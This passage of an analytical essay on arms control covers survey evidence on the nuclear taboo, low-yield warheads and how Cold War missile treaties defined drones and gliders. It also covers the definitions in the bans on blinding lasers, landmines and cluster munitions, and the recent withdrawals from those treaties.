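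The comparison between the two attacks that kill 100,000 people bears most directly on the line against any nuclear use. Changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear changed support by only about seven points, a rough figure because it compares approval with preference. But in the scenario, the alternative to bombing was the deaths of 20,000 of the respondents' own soldiers, and their answers had no real consequences. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) also reports that American approval of the actual bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85 per cent in 1945 to 46 per cent in 2015. People may condemn a past attack and still accept a similar one when asked to imagine being in the middle of a war.

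Later experiments have given mixed results. Goddard and Larkin report that Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. But when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the American experiment with questions that drew attention to ethics and law, they found that norms against attacking civilians did restrain opinion. In Russia, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty area. Such an explosion need not kill anyone, so this is the best survey evidence for a line against any nuclear use.

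Foreign reactions to nuclear use may be weaker than officials expect. In four experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz (2024) found that approval of a nuclear attack was not significantly lower when an ally or partner launched it than when the respondents' own government did (summarised in National Affairs' *Trigger warning*).

In 2025 Sagan and Valentino tested arguments for and against nuclear use by presenting them together, as people would hear them in a real debate. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most arguments. The warning that American use might encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons still reduced support after respondents heard the counterargument, while moral and legal arguments reduced it much less.

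These surveys are fairly strong evidence against the idea that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. They are weaker evidence that the line is fragile, because presidents decide whether to cross it, and they have to consider how the enemy would respond, which the invented news stories largely left out.

### Weapons near the threshold

If small nuclear weapons tempt leaders to cross the line, one response is not to build them. Opponents of the neutron bomb made this argument in the 1960s and again in the 1970s. The bomb was a small warhead, with a yield of about a kiloton, that killed mainly through radiation and did comparatively little damage to buildings. NATO planners wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany without destroying German towns. Critics feared that a weapon with such limited effects would be the first a commander asked to use, and that larger ones would follow.

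After protests in Europe, President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb in 1978. Schelling cites this as a success for the nuclear threshold but leaves out that President Reagan ordered production in 1981. The protests did more to keep the warheads out of Europe than to stop their manufacture, as the United States kept them at home and retired them after the Cold War.

In 1991 two analysts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory proposed nuclear weapons with yields of 10, 100 and 1,000 tons for use against regional enemies such as Iraq. Congress responded in 1993 with the Spratt–Furse amendment, which barred research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. The choice of five kilotons rather than four or six was arbitrary, but the limit could still work because it was a written rule for American laboratories, not a tacit limit between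 enemies. The amendment was meant to keep a gap in explosive power between conventional and nuclear weapons, so that the line against any nuclear use would stay conspicuous.

The George W. Bush administration objected that the law discouraged scientists from studying weapons that might destroy buried bunkers or stocks of germs. Congress repealed it in 2003 but still required its own approval before full development. No new low-yield warhead entered service for another sixteen years, so either the approval requirement was enough to prevent one or the armed forces did not much want one.

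### The case for and against the W76-2

The Trump administration proposed the W76-2, a modified version of an existing submarine warhead, in its Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018. Only the first stage explodes, which cuts the yield from about 90 kilotons to about 5. The navy sent the first ones to sea at the end of 2019.

Supporters wanted to close what they saw as a gap in deterrence. If Russia were losing a war in the Baltic states, it might explode one small nuclear weapon to make NATO stop. The American president could reply with a 90-kiloton warhead, but Russia might not believe that he would risk an all-out war. Aircraft could deliver a smaller bomb, but Russian defences might shoot them down. A low-yield warhead on a submarine missile would arrive within minutes and almost certainly get through. If Russian leaders knew this, they would have less reason to think a limited strike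 could succeed. James Mattis, the defence secretary, told Congress that any use of a nuclear weapon would be a "strategic game-changer", and he supported the low-yield warhead to deter Russia from crossing the line into nuclear use.

Opponents answered that the United States already had hundreds of low-yield bombs and air-launched missiles, and that a president with a convenient option would be more likely to use it. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told the Senate in January 2018 that "a nuclear weapon is a nuclear weapon" and that anyone who used a small one would go on to a bigger one. The same submarines also carry the same missiles with full-size warheads, so a Russian radar operator could not tell which kind of warhead an incoming missile carried.

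This last objection seems to me the strongest, because it does not depend on guessing what a president would find tempting. But it is not decisive, since Russia could see that a single missile would not disarm it and might wait for the explosion before responding. The claim of a gap is harder to assess, because it depends on whether Russian leaders discount the aircraft. Neither camp can show that the warhead changed the outcome of a crisis.

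In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes an Obama administration exercise in which officials had to respond to Russia's use of a low-yield nuclear weapon against NATO troops. One group chose to continue fighting with conventional forces and rally the world against Russia. A more senior group chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had played no part in the attack. The first group was trying to preserve the line against nuclear use by leaving Russia as the only side to have crossed it in the conflict. That option requires no new nuclear weapon, but it does require confidence that Russia would not strike again.

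The 2018 review also proposed a nuclear cruise missile for submarines. President Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress kept paying for it and in 2023 told the navy to have it ready by 2034. Critics worry that an enemy could not distinguish it from the conventional cruise missiles that American submarines often fire. Supporters can reply that none of the many nuclear-capable missiles Russia has fired at Ukraine drew a nuclear response, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

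### Plans for limited use

American officials often describe Russian policy as "escalate to de-escalate", meaning that Russia would use a few nuclear weapons to end a conventional war on its own terms. Russia's published doctrine does not use the phrase, and specialists disagree about whether it describes Russia's actual plans. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on Russian military papers from 2008 to 2014 that discussed using tactical nuclear weapons fairly early in a war between major powers.

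Russia has also changed its public threshold for nuclear use. Its 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. In November 2024 President Putin replaced this condition with a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The new condition is vaguer and probably easier to meet, since a country can lose territory without ceasing to exist. Russia also claims parts of Ukraine as its own, so a literal reader could say that Ukraine's ordinary counter-attacks already threaten Russia's territorial integrity.

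The United States has been moving in a similar direction. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, relays an NBC report that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, was preparing a strategy that put more emphasis on tactical weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) was published in late August. According to its *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), defence officials were previewing the programme in public by September. Donlevy (2026), in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, calls it the first return to tactical weapons since President George H. W. Bush gave up most American ones in the 1990s.

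Schelling wrote the foreword to a 2013 book on nuclear stability that Colby co-edited. But in 2005 Schelling had warned that advertising a need for new nuclear weapons could weaken an inhibition that served American interests. Supporters of the new strategy can answer that Russia already has far more tactical weapons, and that a threat nobody believes also fails to protect the line against nuclear use.

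The war in Ukraine is the most serious recent test of the line against nuclear use. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no ally bound by treaty to defend it. In the autumn of 2022, as Russian forces retreated, Putin made nuclear threats that American officials feared he might carry out. Russia had not used a nuclear weapon by November 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Russia's grinding war in Ukraine shows the impotence of nuclear weapons*, argues that Russia's nuclear arsenal, the world's largest, has not helped it on the battlefield. Ukrainian troops are spread out, as the guerrillas were in Vietnam, so one small weapon would have destroyed little. American officials had also privately warned of severe consequences, and China, whose trade Russia needed, had publicly opposed nuclear threats. A nuclear explosion of any size would also have been much harder to deny than the use of tear gas.

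## Drones, glide vehicles and treaties that defined weapons by how they fly

The line against nuclear use rests on almost no written definitions. But during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow also negotiated treaties that limited missiles by number and measurement, so the drafters had to define exactly what a missile was. They based their definitions on the missiles they knew, and engineers later built armed drones and hypersonic gliders that only partly fit them.

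### What counted as a missile

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the treaty was the first to ban a category of weapon that both sides had already deployed and considered vital.

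The treaty text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), defines missiles mainly by how they fly. A ballistic missile follows a ballistic trajectory "over most of its flight path", coasting like a thrown stone once its engines burn out. A cruise missile is "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The ban covered either kind only if it was a ground-launched "weapon-delivery vehicle", so missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal.

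The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance its owner had tested it to, and a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, whether or not anyone had flown it that far.

The ballistic missile rule depended on test flights, which other countries can track fairly easily, but the owner chooses how far to fire. In 2012 Russia flew its RS-26 missile about 5,800 kilometres, then twice flew it only about 2,050. The long flight put the missile above the treaty's upper limit, so most analysts thought the shorter tests were legal. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, had told senators in 1988 that one long flight would have this effect, though the State Department later added that it might not if the missile had carried a different payload. The cruise missile rule was harder to exploit because it depended on how far the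 missile could fly, but observers had to estimate that from its fuel, its weight and flights that might have stopped well short of its maximum range.

### An armed drone, clause by clause

Russia argued that American armed drones were banned cruise missiles. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, dated the violation to 1999, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). A drone such as the Reaper, a large propeller-driven aircraft, matches much of the definition of a banned cruise missile.

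- *Unmanned*: nobody is on board. The Congressional Research Service suggests that remote piloting might take a drone outside this word, but the American armed forces themselves called such aircraft "unmanned aerial vehicles", or UAVs.
- *Self-propelled*: it has an engine.
- *Aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path*: it flies on its wings from take-off to landing.
- *Ground-launched*: it takes off from a runway. A cruise missile leaves a separate launcher behind and a drone does not, but the treaty does not define "ground-launched" by that difference.
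- *Weapon-delivery vehicle*: in diplomatic notes of May 1988, reproduced by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the two governments agreed that this meant a missile tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon". A Reaper carries missiles and bombs.
- *Range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres*: a drone that cruises at 300 kilometres an hour for 14 hours covers 4,200 kilometres before its tanks are empty.

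American officials answered that a drone is an aircraft. Jon Wolfsthal, then at the White House, said that "a UAV is a UAV. It is not a cruise missile", as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 13*. This assumed the point in dispute, which was whether the treaty's definition of a cruise missile included UAVs. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, gave Congress a better argument in December 2014, when he described drones as "two-way, reusable systems". Unlike a cruise missile, which destroys itself when it delivers its warhead, a drone releases its weapons and flies home.

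The definition of a cruise missile does not mention a one-way trip, but other parts of the treaty seem to imply one. The treaty measures range from the point of launch to the "point of impact", which an aircraft that lands does not have. The notes of 1988 also apply the term "weapon-delivery vehicle" to missiles, and few people would call a Reaper a missile. Under international law, states must read a treaty's words in context and in light of its purpose, which here was to remove missiles like those the two sides had aimed at targets in Europe.

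Thomas Moore, a former Senate committee aide, gave a weaker American reply in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). He objected that Russia had produced no evidence that any drone was a weapon-delivery vehicle, but by then the United States had been firing missiles from drones for more than a decade.

Russia has the better argument on the definition alone, but the American reading is probably correct when the rest of the treaty is considered. That reading relies on a distinction that the drafters had no reason to write down in 1987, and it would not exempt every drone. The long-range attack drones that Russia and Ukraine have launched at each other since 2022 closely fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, since they take off from the ground, fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on their targets.

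Russian officials apparently understood the American point. In TASS's *US refused to add corrections on UCAVs to INF Treaty*, published after the treaty had ended, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov says that Russia knew the difference "perfectly well" and proposed a protocol to exclude drones because they return to base, but that the Americans refused. This is only the Russian account, but a refusal would not be surprising, since a formal amendment needed ratification and might have looked like an admission that the drones had been illegal.

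### The 9M729: agreement on the words, not the facts

A different dispute ended the treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Both sides agreed that the 9M729 was a ground-launched cruise missile, and that the treaty banned it if it could fly 500 kilometres. Russia said it could not, and that its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres.

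Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the American case in November 2018. The treaty allowed each side to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia first fired the 9M729 from such a launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile of forbidden range. This would explain why the United States, which noticed the tests in 2008, made no formal accusation until 2014. Its analysts first had to establish that the missile was meant for launch from land.

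In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729's canister to foreign military attachés and said the missile was longer than an older, legal one only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American officials stayed away, arguing correctly that nobody could tell a missile's range from a canister on display. But they never published the test data, so outsiders had to trust their account, which NATO's other members had endorsed in December 2018. The treaty's inspections might have helped, but they had ended in 2001, a few years before Russia, by Coats's account, began to develop the missile.

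President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the Russian missile and China, which had never been a party and was building similar missiles. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. Russia had used the argument about drones as a counter-charge, but that argument did not cause the withdrawal, and clearer wording about drones would not have prevented it. Both governments had other reasons to want to leave. Russian officials had complained since at least 2007 that the treaty barred Russia from having missiles that neighbouring countries could have.

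Another Russian complaint involved both the treaty's wording and the capabilities of a launcher. The United States had installed Mk-41 launchers in Romania for missile defence, and the ship-based version of the Mk-41 can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty classified a launcher by what that type had launched or contained, and the United States said the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a cruise missile from an Mk-41 on land. The test made the Russian worry look more reasonable, though it did not prove that the launchers in Romania could do the same.

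### Gliders and New START

A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, like a ballistic missile's warhead. It then re-enters the atmosphere fairly soon after launch and glides a long distance at more than five times the speed of sound, as Bugos (2023) explains in *Arms Control Tomorrow*. It can manoeuvre on the way, so a defender finds it harder to predict where it will land.

This way of flying fits neither INF definition well. A weapon that travels 6,000 kilometres and glides for the last 4,500 is ballistic for at most a quarter of its path. It uses lift for the rest, but the glider has no engine, so it is arguably not "self-propelled" and not a cruise missile either. A ground-launched glider with a range of 2,000 kilometres might therefore have fallen outside the INF Treaty, though neither party deployed one before the treaty ended.

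New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, covered longer-range weapons and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Its definition of a ballistic missile also required a ballistic trajectory for most of the flight. Péczeli (2024) points out in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that the treaty did not cover hypersonic gliders and cruise missiles as such, but applied when an intercontinental ballistic missile carried the glider.

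That was how the treaty covered Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider that Russia put into service in December 2019. Russia mounted it on the SS-19, an old intercontinental missile that the treaty already counted. The rules applied to every missile of that type, so replacing a missile's warheads with a glider did not remove that missile from the total. Russia accepted this and showed the system to American inspectors before deploying it. A new rocket that had only ever carried a glider would have been a harder case, because its owner could have argued that it was not a ballistic missile.

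Other new weapons had no such link to an existing missile. They included two that Russia was developing, the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik. Article V allowed a party that saw "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" emerging to raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where American and Russian officials discussed the treaty. The two sides could agree to bring the weapon under the limits, but neither had to agree, or to delay deployment while they talked.

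The two governments had disagreed about this clause from the beginning. The United States was working on long-range gliders with conventional warheads, and it said during the negotiations that it would not regard non-nuclear weapons outside the treaty's definitions as new kinds of strategic arms. Russia did not accept that reading. Neither Poseidon nor Burevestnik ever came under the treaty's limits.

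Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit has replaced it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes a Russian offer of September 2025 to keep the numerical limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty ended without an American reply. In late September 2026 the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen that November (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security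 Amid EU Militarization*), but this agreement did not limit any country's weapons.

### "Other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was an earlier attempt to cover weapons that nobody had yet built. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two small sites each for shooting down long-range missiles, later reduced to one, so that neither could defend its whole territory. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based ABM systems.

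The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors, so they addressed ABM systems "based on other physical principles" in Agreed Statement D. If anyone created such systems, the parties would discuss specific limits on them in a standing commission and adopt those limits by amendment.

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty permitted the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the argument. On his "broad" reading, Article V's ban on testing ABM systems in space covered only systems made of the components listed in Article II, so it did not apply to lasers. He argued that Agreed Statement D would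 have been unnecessary if the treaty had already covered future technology, and that the statement restricted only deployment.

Defenders of the traditional, "narrow" reading pointed to the word "currently" as a sign that the list described the technology of 1972 and that the definition itself depended on what a system did. They also argued that Agreed Statement D was still necessary under their reading, because the treaty allowed some development of fixed, land-based systems and the statement ensured that neither side could deploy a fixed laser without the other's agreement. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the broad reading, while Paul Nitze, who had served under him, came to support it.

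The narrow reading was stronger, because the broad one made the word "currently" almost redundant and left each side free to test the most ambitious new defences in space, where the treaty was strictest. Sofaer also relied on the secret negotiating record, which he thought showed that the Soviet side had resisted a ban on future systems. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record and concluded in 1987 that it did not justify abandoning the traditional, narrow reading.

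Within days of McFarlane's remarks, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. Congress then restricted money for tests that the narrow reading prohibited, and President Clinton formally returned to that reading in 1993. The catch-all clause caused years of argument, but it probably also helped to delay testing in space. The treaty ended in 2002 because President George W. Bush wanted a national defence that used ordinary interceptors, which the treaty plainly forbade.

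The ABM dispute made senators more careful when they considered the INF Treaty in 1988. They asked whether it covered missiles carrying lasers or other future weapons, and in notes that May the two governments agreed that it applied to weapons based on "current or future technologies". This settled which missile payloads the treaty covered, but left its description of a missile unchanged. The notes' broad phrase "to carry or be used as a weapon" later made it easier for Russia to argue that an armed drone was a weapon-delivery vehicle.

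### Keeping a definition up to date

Compliance is easier to verify when definitions are precise. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. The Soviet Union promised that the factory would ship nothing smaller than the launch canister of an SS-20, its main intermediate-range missile, but big enough to be an SS-20 with its nose section removed. Inspectors could therefore measure what came out and ignore anything smaller than the canister. But the rule worked only for the SS-20 and other large missiles, so a new missile of forbidden range could have left without inspection if it was small enough.

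A definition based on what a weapon does, like the one in the ABM Treaty, can cover inventions that the drafters did not foresee. It also leaves governments more room to disagree about whether the treaty covers a new invention, usually after one of them has paid to develop it. Defining a weapon by what it was designed to do, as some bans on other weapons do, raises a similar difficulty because inspectors cannot measure a purpose.

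Negotiators have tried several ways to reduce this trade-off. Standing commissions let officials settle details privately and without a new treaty. The ABM Treaty's commission agreed in 1978 on what testing "in an ABM mode" meant, a phrase the treaty had left vague. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission was much less successful with the 9M729. It met in 2016, for the first time since 2000, and again in 2017, but it could not overrule either side, and Russia denied the basic facts.

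Amendments can change the definition itself, but they are slow. In the 1990s the United States wanted to build defences against shorter-range missiles, and it needed to distinguish them from the defences the ABM Treaty limited. After four years of talks, negotiators signed agreements in 1997 that allowed interceptors with speeds of up to three kilometres a second, as long as neither side tested them against targets that flew faster than five kilometres a second or farther than 3,500 kilometres. The new limits were precise, but they never took effect. The agreements faced strong opposition in the Senate, and Clinton never submitted them.

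A written understanding can be much faster. The notes of May 1988 came 27 days after the Soviet foreign minister sent a letter on the subject. A similar exchange could probably have excluded reusable drones from the INF Treaty. But in 1988 both governments wanted the treaty ratified, and by the 2010s they were using its definitions to accuse each other of violations.

Catch-all clauses differ in whether a party may deploy a new weapon while the parties disagree about it. Agreed Statement D, on the narrow reading, prevented deployment until both sides had agreed on limits, whereas Article V of New START allowed deployment during the talks. Requiring agreement first restrains new weapons better, but governments are less likely to accept that requirement when they have promising weapons in development, as the United States did in 2010.

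Péczeli suggests that a successor to New START could explicitly name ground-launched gliders of intercontinental range, whatever they carry, or that a separate treaty could cap their number. For technologies that inspectors cannot count, she sees more promise in political commitments, which need no ratification and are easier to revise. But such commitments are also easier to drop and usually come without inspections. Russia's 2025 offer was a commitment of this kind. It could have kept the old limits in place while negotiators worked on new definitions, but it would have given American inspectors no right to check Russia's compliance.

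## Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions: simple bans with detailed definitions

Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, each time with a short prohibition and a technical definition of the weapons it covered. These bans depend more on what a weapon's designers meant it to do than the rules checked at Votkinsk, where inspectors could measure whatever left the factory. The definitions have caused arguments, but the most serious setbacks came in 2024–26, when states that had accepted the definitions left two of the treaties.

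### Lasers designed to blind

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids parties to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban applies even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions", so a maker cannot avoid it by adding a second use, which the "sole object" wording of 1899 allowed.

The protocol defines permanent blindness medically, as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, and equates serious disability with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. (Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from a sign that a person with normal sight can read at 200.) The ban protects only the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. A laser meant to injure people looking through binoculars or a gunsight, which concentrate the beam, therefore seems to fall outside the ban.

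Rangefinders and target designators remain lawful, as do dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. The protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate use, but parties must take feasible precautions against it, such as training their troops.

These exceptions probably made agreement possible. In *United States, Memorandum of Law*, which the ICRC reprinted in 1993, American military lawyers found no legal bar to using lasers against soldiers. In January 1995 an American delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Nine months later his government accepted a ban that exempted those lasers.

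A definition covering every laser able to blind would have been much harder to accept. Whether a laser can blind depends partly on distance. Far from the source, a beam's intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a dazzler is about 16 times as intense at 100 metres as at 400. A dazzler that is harmless at 400 metres might injure someone at 100.

The drawback of the protocol's wording is that someone has to establish what a weapon's designers intended. Sometimes the maker advertises it, as a Chinese company did in 1995 when it offered the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser, and promoted its ability to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The LCMS, an American laser for rifles, was harder to classify because the army described it as a device for finding and jamming optical sights, but it could also damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled it in October 1995.

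Injuries are weaker evidence of a weapon's design. The CIA reported that Iraqi lasers had caused more than 4,000 documented eye casualties among Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, and inferred from the number that Iraq had used some lasers specifically to injure people. But soldiers can deliberately point an ordinary rangefinder at someone's eyes. Doing so would probably not break the protocol's main prohibition, which depends on the weapon's design, although it would be hard to reconcile with the duty to take precautions.

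A dispute in the South China Sea shows what the definition leaves out. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors with a military-grade laser. China said its crew had used a handheld speed detector and a green pointer. Even if the Philippine account is right, the laser caused no permanent blindness.

There is little public evidence that any army has since fielded blinding lasers on a large scale. But few armies depended on them in 1995, so the ban has not faced a severe test.

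### Mines that a person sets off

Parties to the landmine convention promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. The convention defines these as mines designed to explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". It therefore allows a Claymore mine, which sprays steel balls, if a soldier detonates it, but bans it if it has a tripwire.

A 1996 CCW protocol covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The word "primarily" could have let a maker claim that a mine had some other main purpose, and the 1997 convention dropped it.

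They did exempt anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. The victim is then a person, often a deminer, even though the mine was designed for vehicles. The treaty describes tampering as an intentional disturbance, which has led to a long argument about mines with tripwires or very sensitive fuzes. The Red Cross and campaigners hold that the ban covers any mine a passer-by could set off by accident. Several governments have answered that a mine designed for vehicles is not an antipersonnel mine, whatever its fuze. The campaigners' reading suits the treaty's purpose better, but the word "designed" gives their opponents a reasonable argument.

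The United States failed to get an exemption from the Mine Ban Treaty for systems that scatter antipersonnel mines among anti-tank mines, even though its antipersonnel mines were built to destroy themselves after a set time. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the treaty still bans the "non-persistent" mines that a December 2025 directive gives American commanders more freedom to use.

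### The cluster munition checklist

A cluster munition opens and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many do not explode when they land, and these injure people later. The demining charity MAG (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, about 87 per cent of them civilians.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions defines a cluster munition as a munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. The definition excludes munitions that dispense smoke or flares, produce electronic effects, or serve only for air defence. It also excludes any weapon that meets five conditions intended to avoid area effects and the danger from unexploded submunitions. The table applies these conditions to BONUS, a French-Swedish artillery shell, and the CBU-105, an American bomb.

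| Condition | BONUS | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Yes (2) | No (40) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes (about 6.5 kg) | No (about 3.4 kg) |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes |

A weapon must meet all five conditions, so the convention bans the CBU-105 but not BONUS.

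The limit on the number of submunitions matters even if the electronics fail. Twelve American M26 rockets scatter 7,728 submunitions, and a failure rate of 10 per cent would leave about 770 unexploded on the ground. Twelve exempt weapons could release at most 108, so the same failure rate would leave about 11.

The drafters had reason not to rely on safety devices alone. Israel used M85 submunitions with self-destruct fuzes in Lebanon in 2006. Tests had suggested that about 1 per cent would fail, but researchers who examined the strike sites estimated a failure rate closer to 10 per cent. In Yemen in 2015, CBU-105s also left unexploded submunitions, despite their back-up mechanisms.

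To meet the third condition, a submunition must find its own target. A BONUS submunition scans the ground with sensors as it falls and fires a slug of metal at anything it detects that resembles a vehicle. The gunners choose the area, but nobody chooses the particular vehicle, so BONUS arguably fits the working sense of an autonomous weapon. The drafters treated the condition as a safeguard, because a submunition that attacks one object endangers fewer people than dozens that explode wherever they land. But the condition refers only to a "single target object" and does not require the sensors to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

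### What a definition based on design can do

The main advantage of design-based definitions is that they can still apply when technology changes. Russia's POM-3 mine, used in Ukraine, detects footsteps with a seismic sensor. Few armies had anything similar in 1997, yet the mine clearly meets the convention's definition. So does an antipersonnel mine dropped by a drone. The missile treaties, which described how a weapon flew, were harder to apply to new inventions. A definition based on design also excludes equipment that armies consider essential, such as rangefinders, which makes more armies willing to accept the ban.

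However, the evidence of a designer's purpose may be in files that only the maker can open, and the maker has an interest in describing the weapon as something else. The cluster munitions convention reduces this problem by adding numerical limits. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without asking what anyone intended, but numerical limits are easier to design around. A manufacturer could build a legal weapon with nine submunitions of 4.1 kilograms each, provided it had the required sensors and electronics. Negotiators in Geneva have had to face a separate dispute over which kind of definition suits autonomous weapons.

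### Six withdrawals

Lithuania was the first state to leave either treaty, withdrawing from the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025 after giving notice in September 2024. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the President of the 12MSP on Lithuania's Deposit of Instrument* (2024) calls this the first withdrawal from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had never made, stockpiled or used cluster munitions. In its notice to the United Nations (2024), it said it had hoped that neighbouring states would also join, but that Russia had instead used the weapons widely in Ukraine.

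Lithuania also argued that newer cluster munitions were safer because they had features such as self-destruction. This is its weakest reason, because a weapon that met all five conditions would have been lawful under the convention. Lithuania needed to leave only if it wanted weapons that failed at least one. According to Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024), its defence minister argued more simply that a country preparing its defence should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. There was little debate, and the government did not consult its own commission on humanitarian law, according to the Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails*.

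In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine convention too. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) says their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026.

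All five cited the danger from Russia or the worsening security situation, but their military arguments differed. Estonia's notice to the United Nations (2025) describes withdrawal as a "limited and proportionate response", and Latvia's (2025) says nothing else could replace what mines add to its defences. Lithuania's (2025), the most detailed, says mines would slow an invasion, strengthen physical barriers and wear down enemy troops psychologically. Finland's (2025) refers to preparing for a long, large-scale war, while Poland's (2025) says an enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

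These reasons suggest that governments had changed their minds about the weapon's value. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), from the Swedish defence research agency FOI, reaches a similar conclusion about Finland. It lists political, demographic and economic causes, but gives most weight to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Finland destroyed more than a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012. According to Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, it now plans to buy another million for €100 million, with production starting in 2028.

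### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20 of the landmine convention, a state that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when armies would be most tempted to use mines. But the clause also gives a state that fears war a reason to leave while still at peace.

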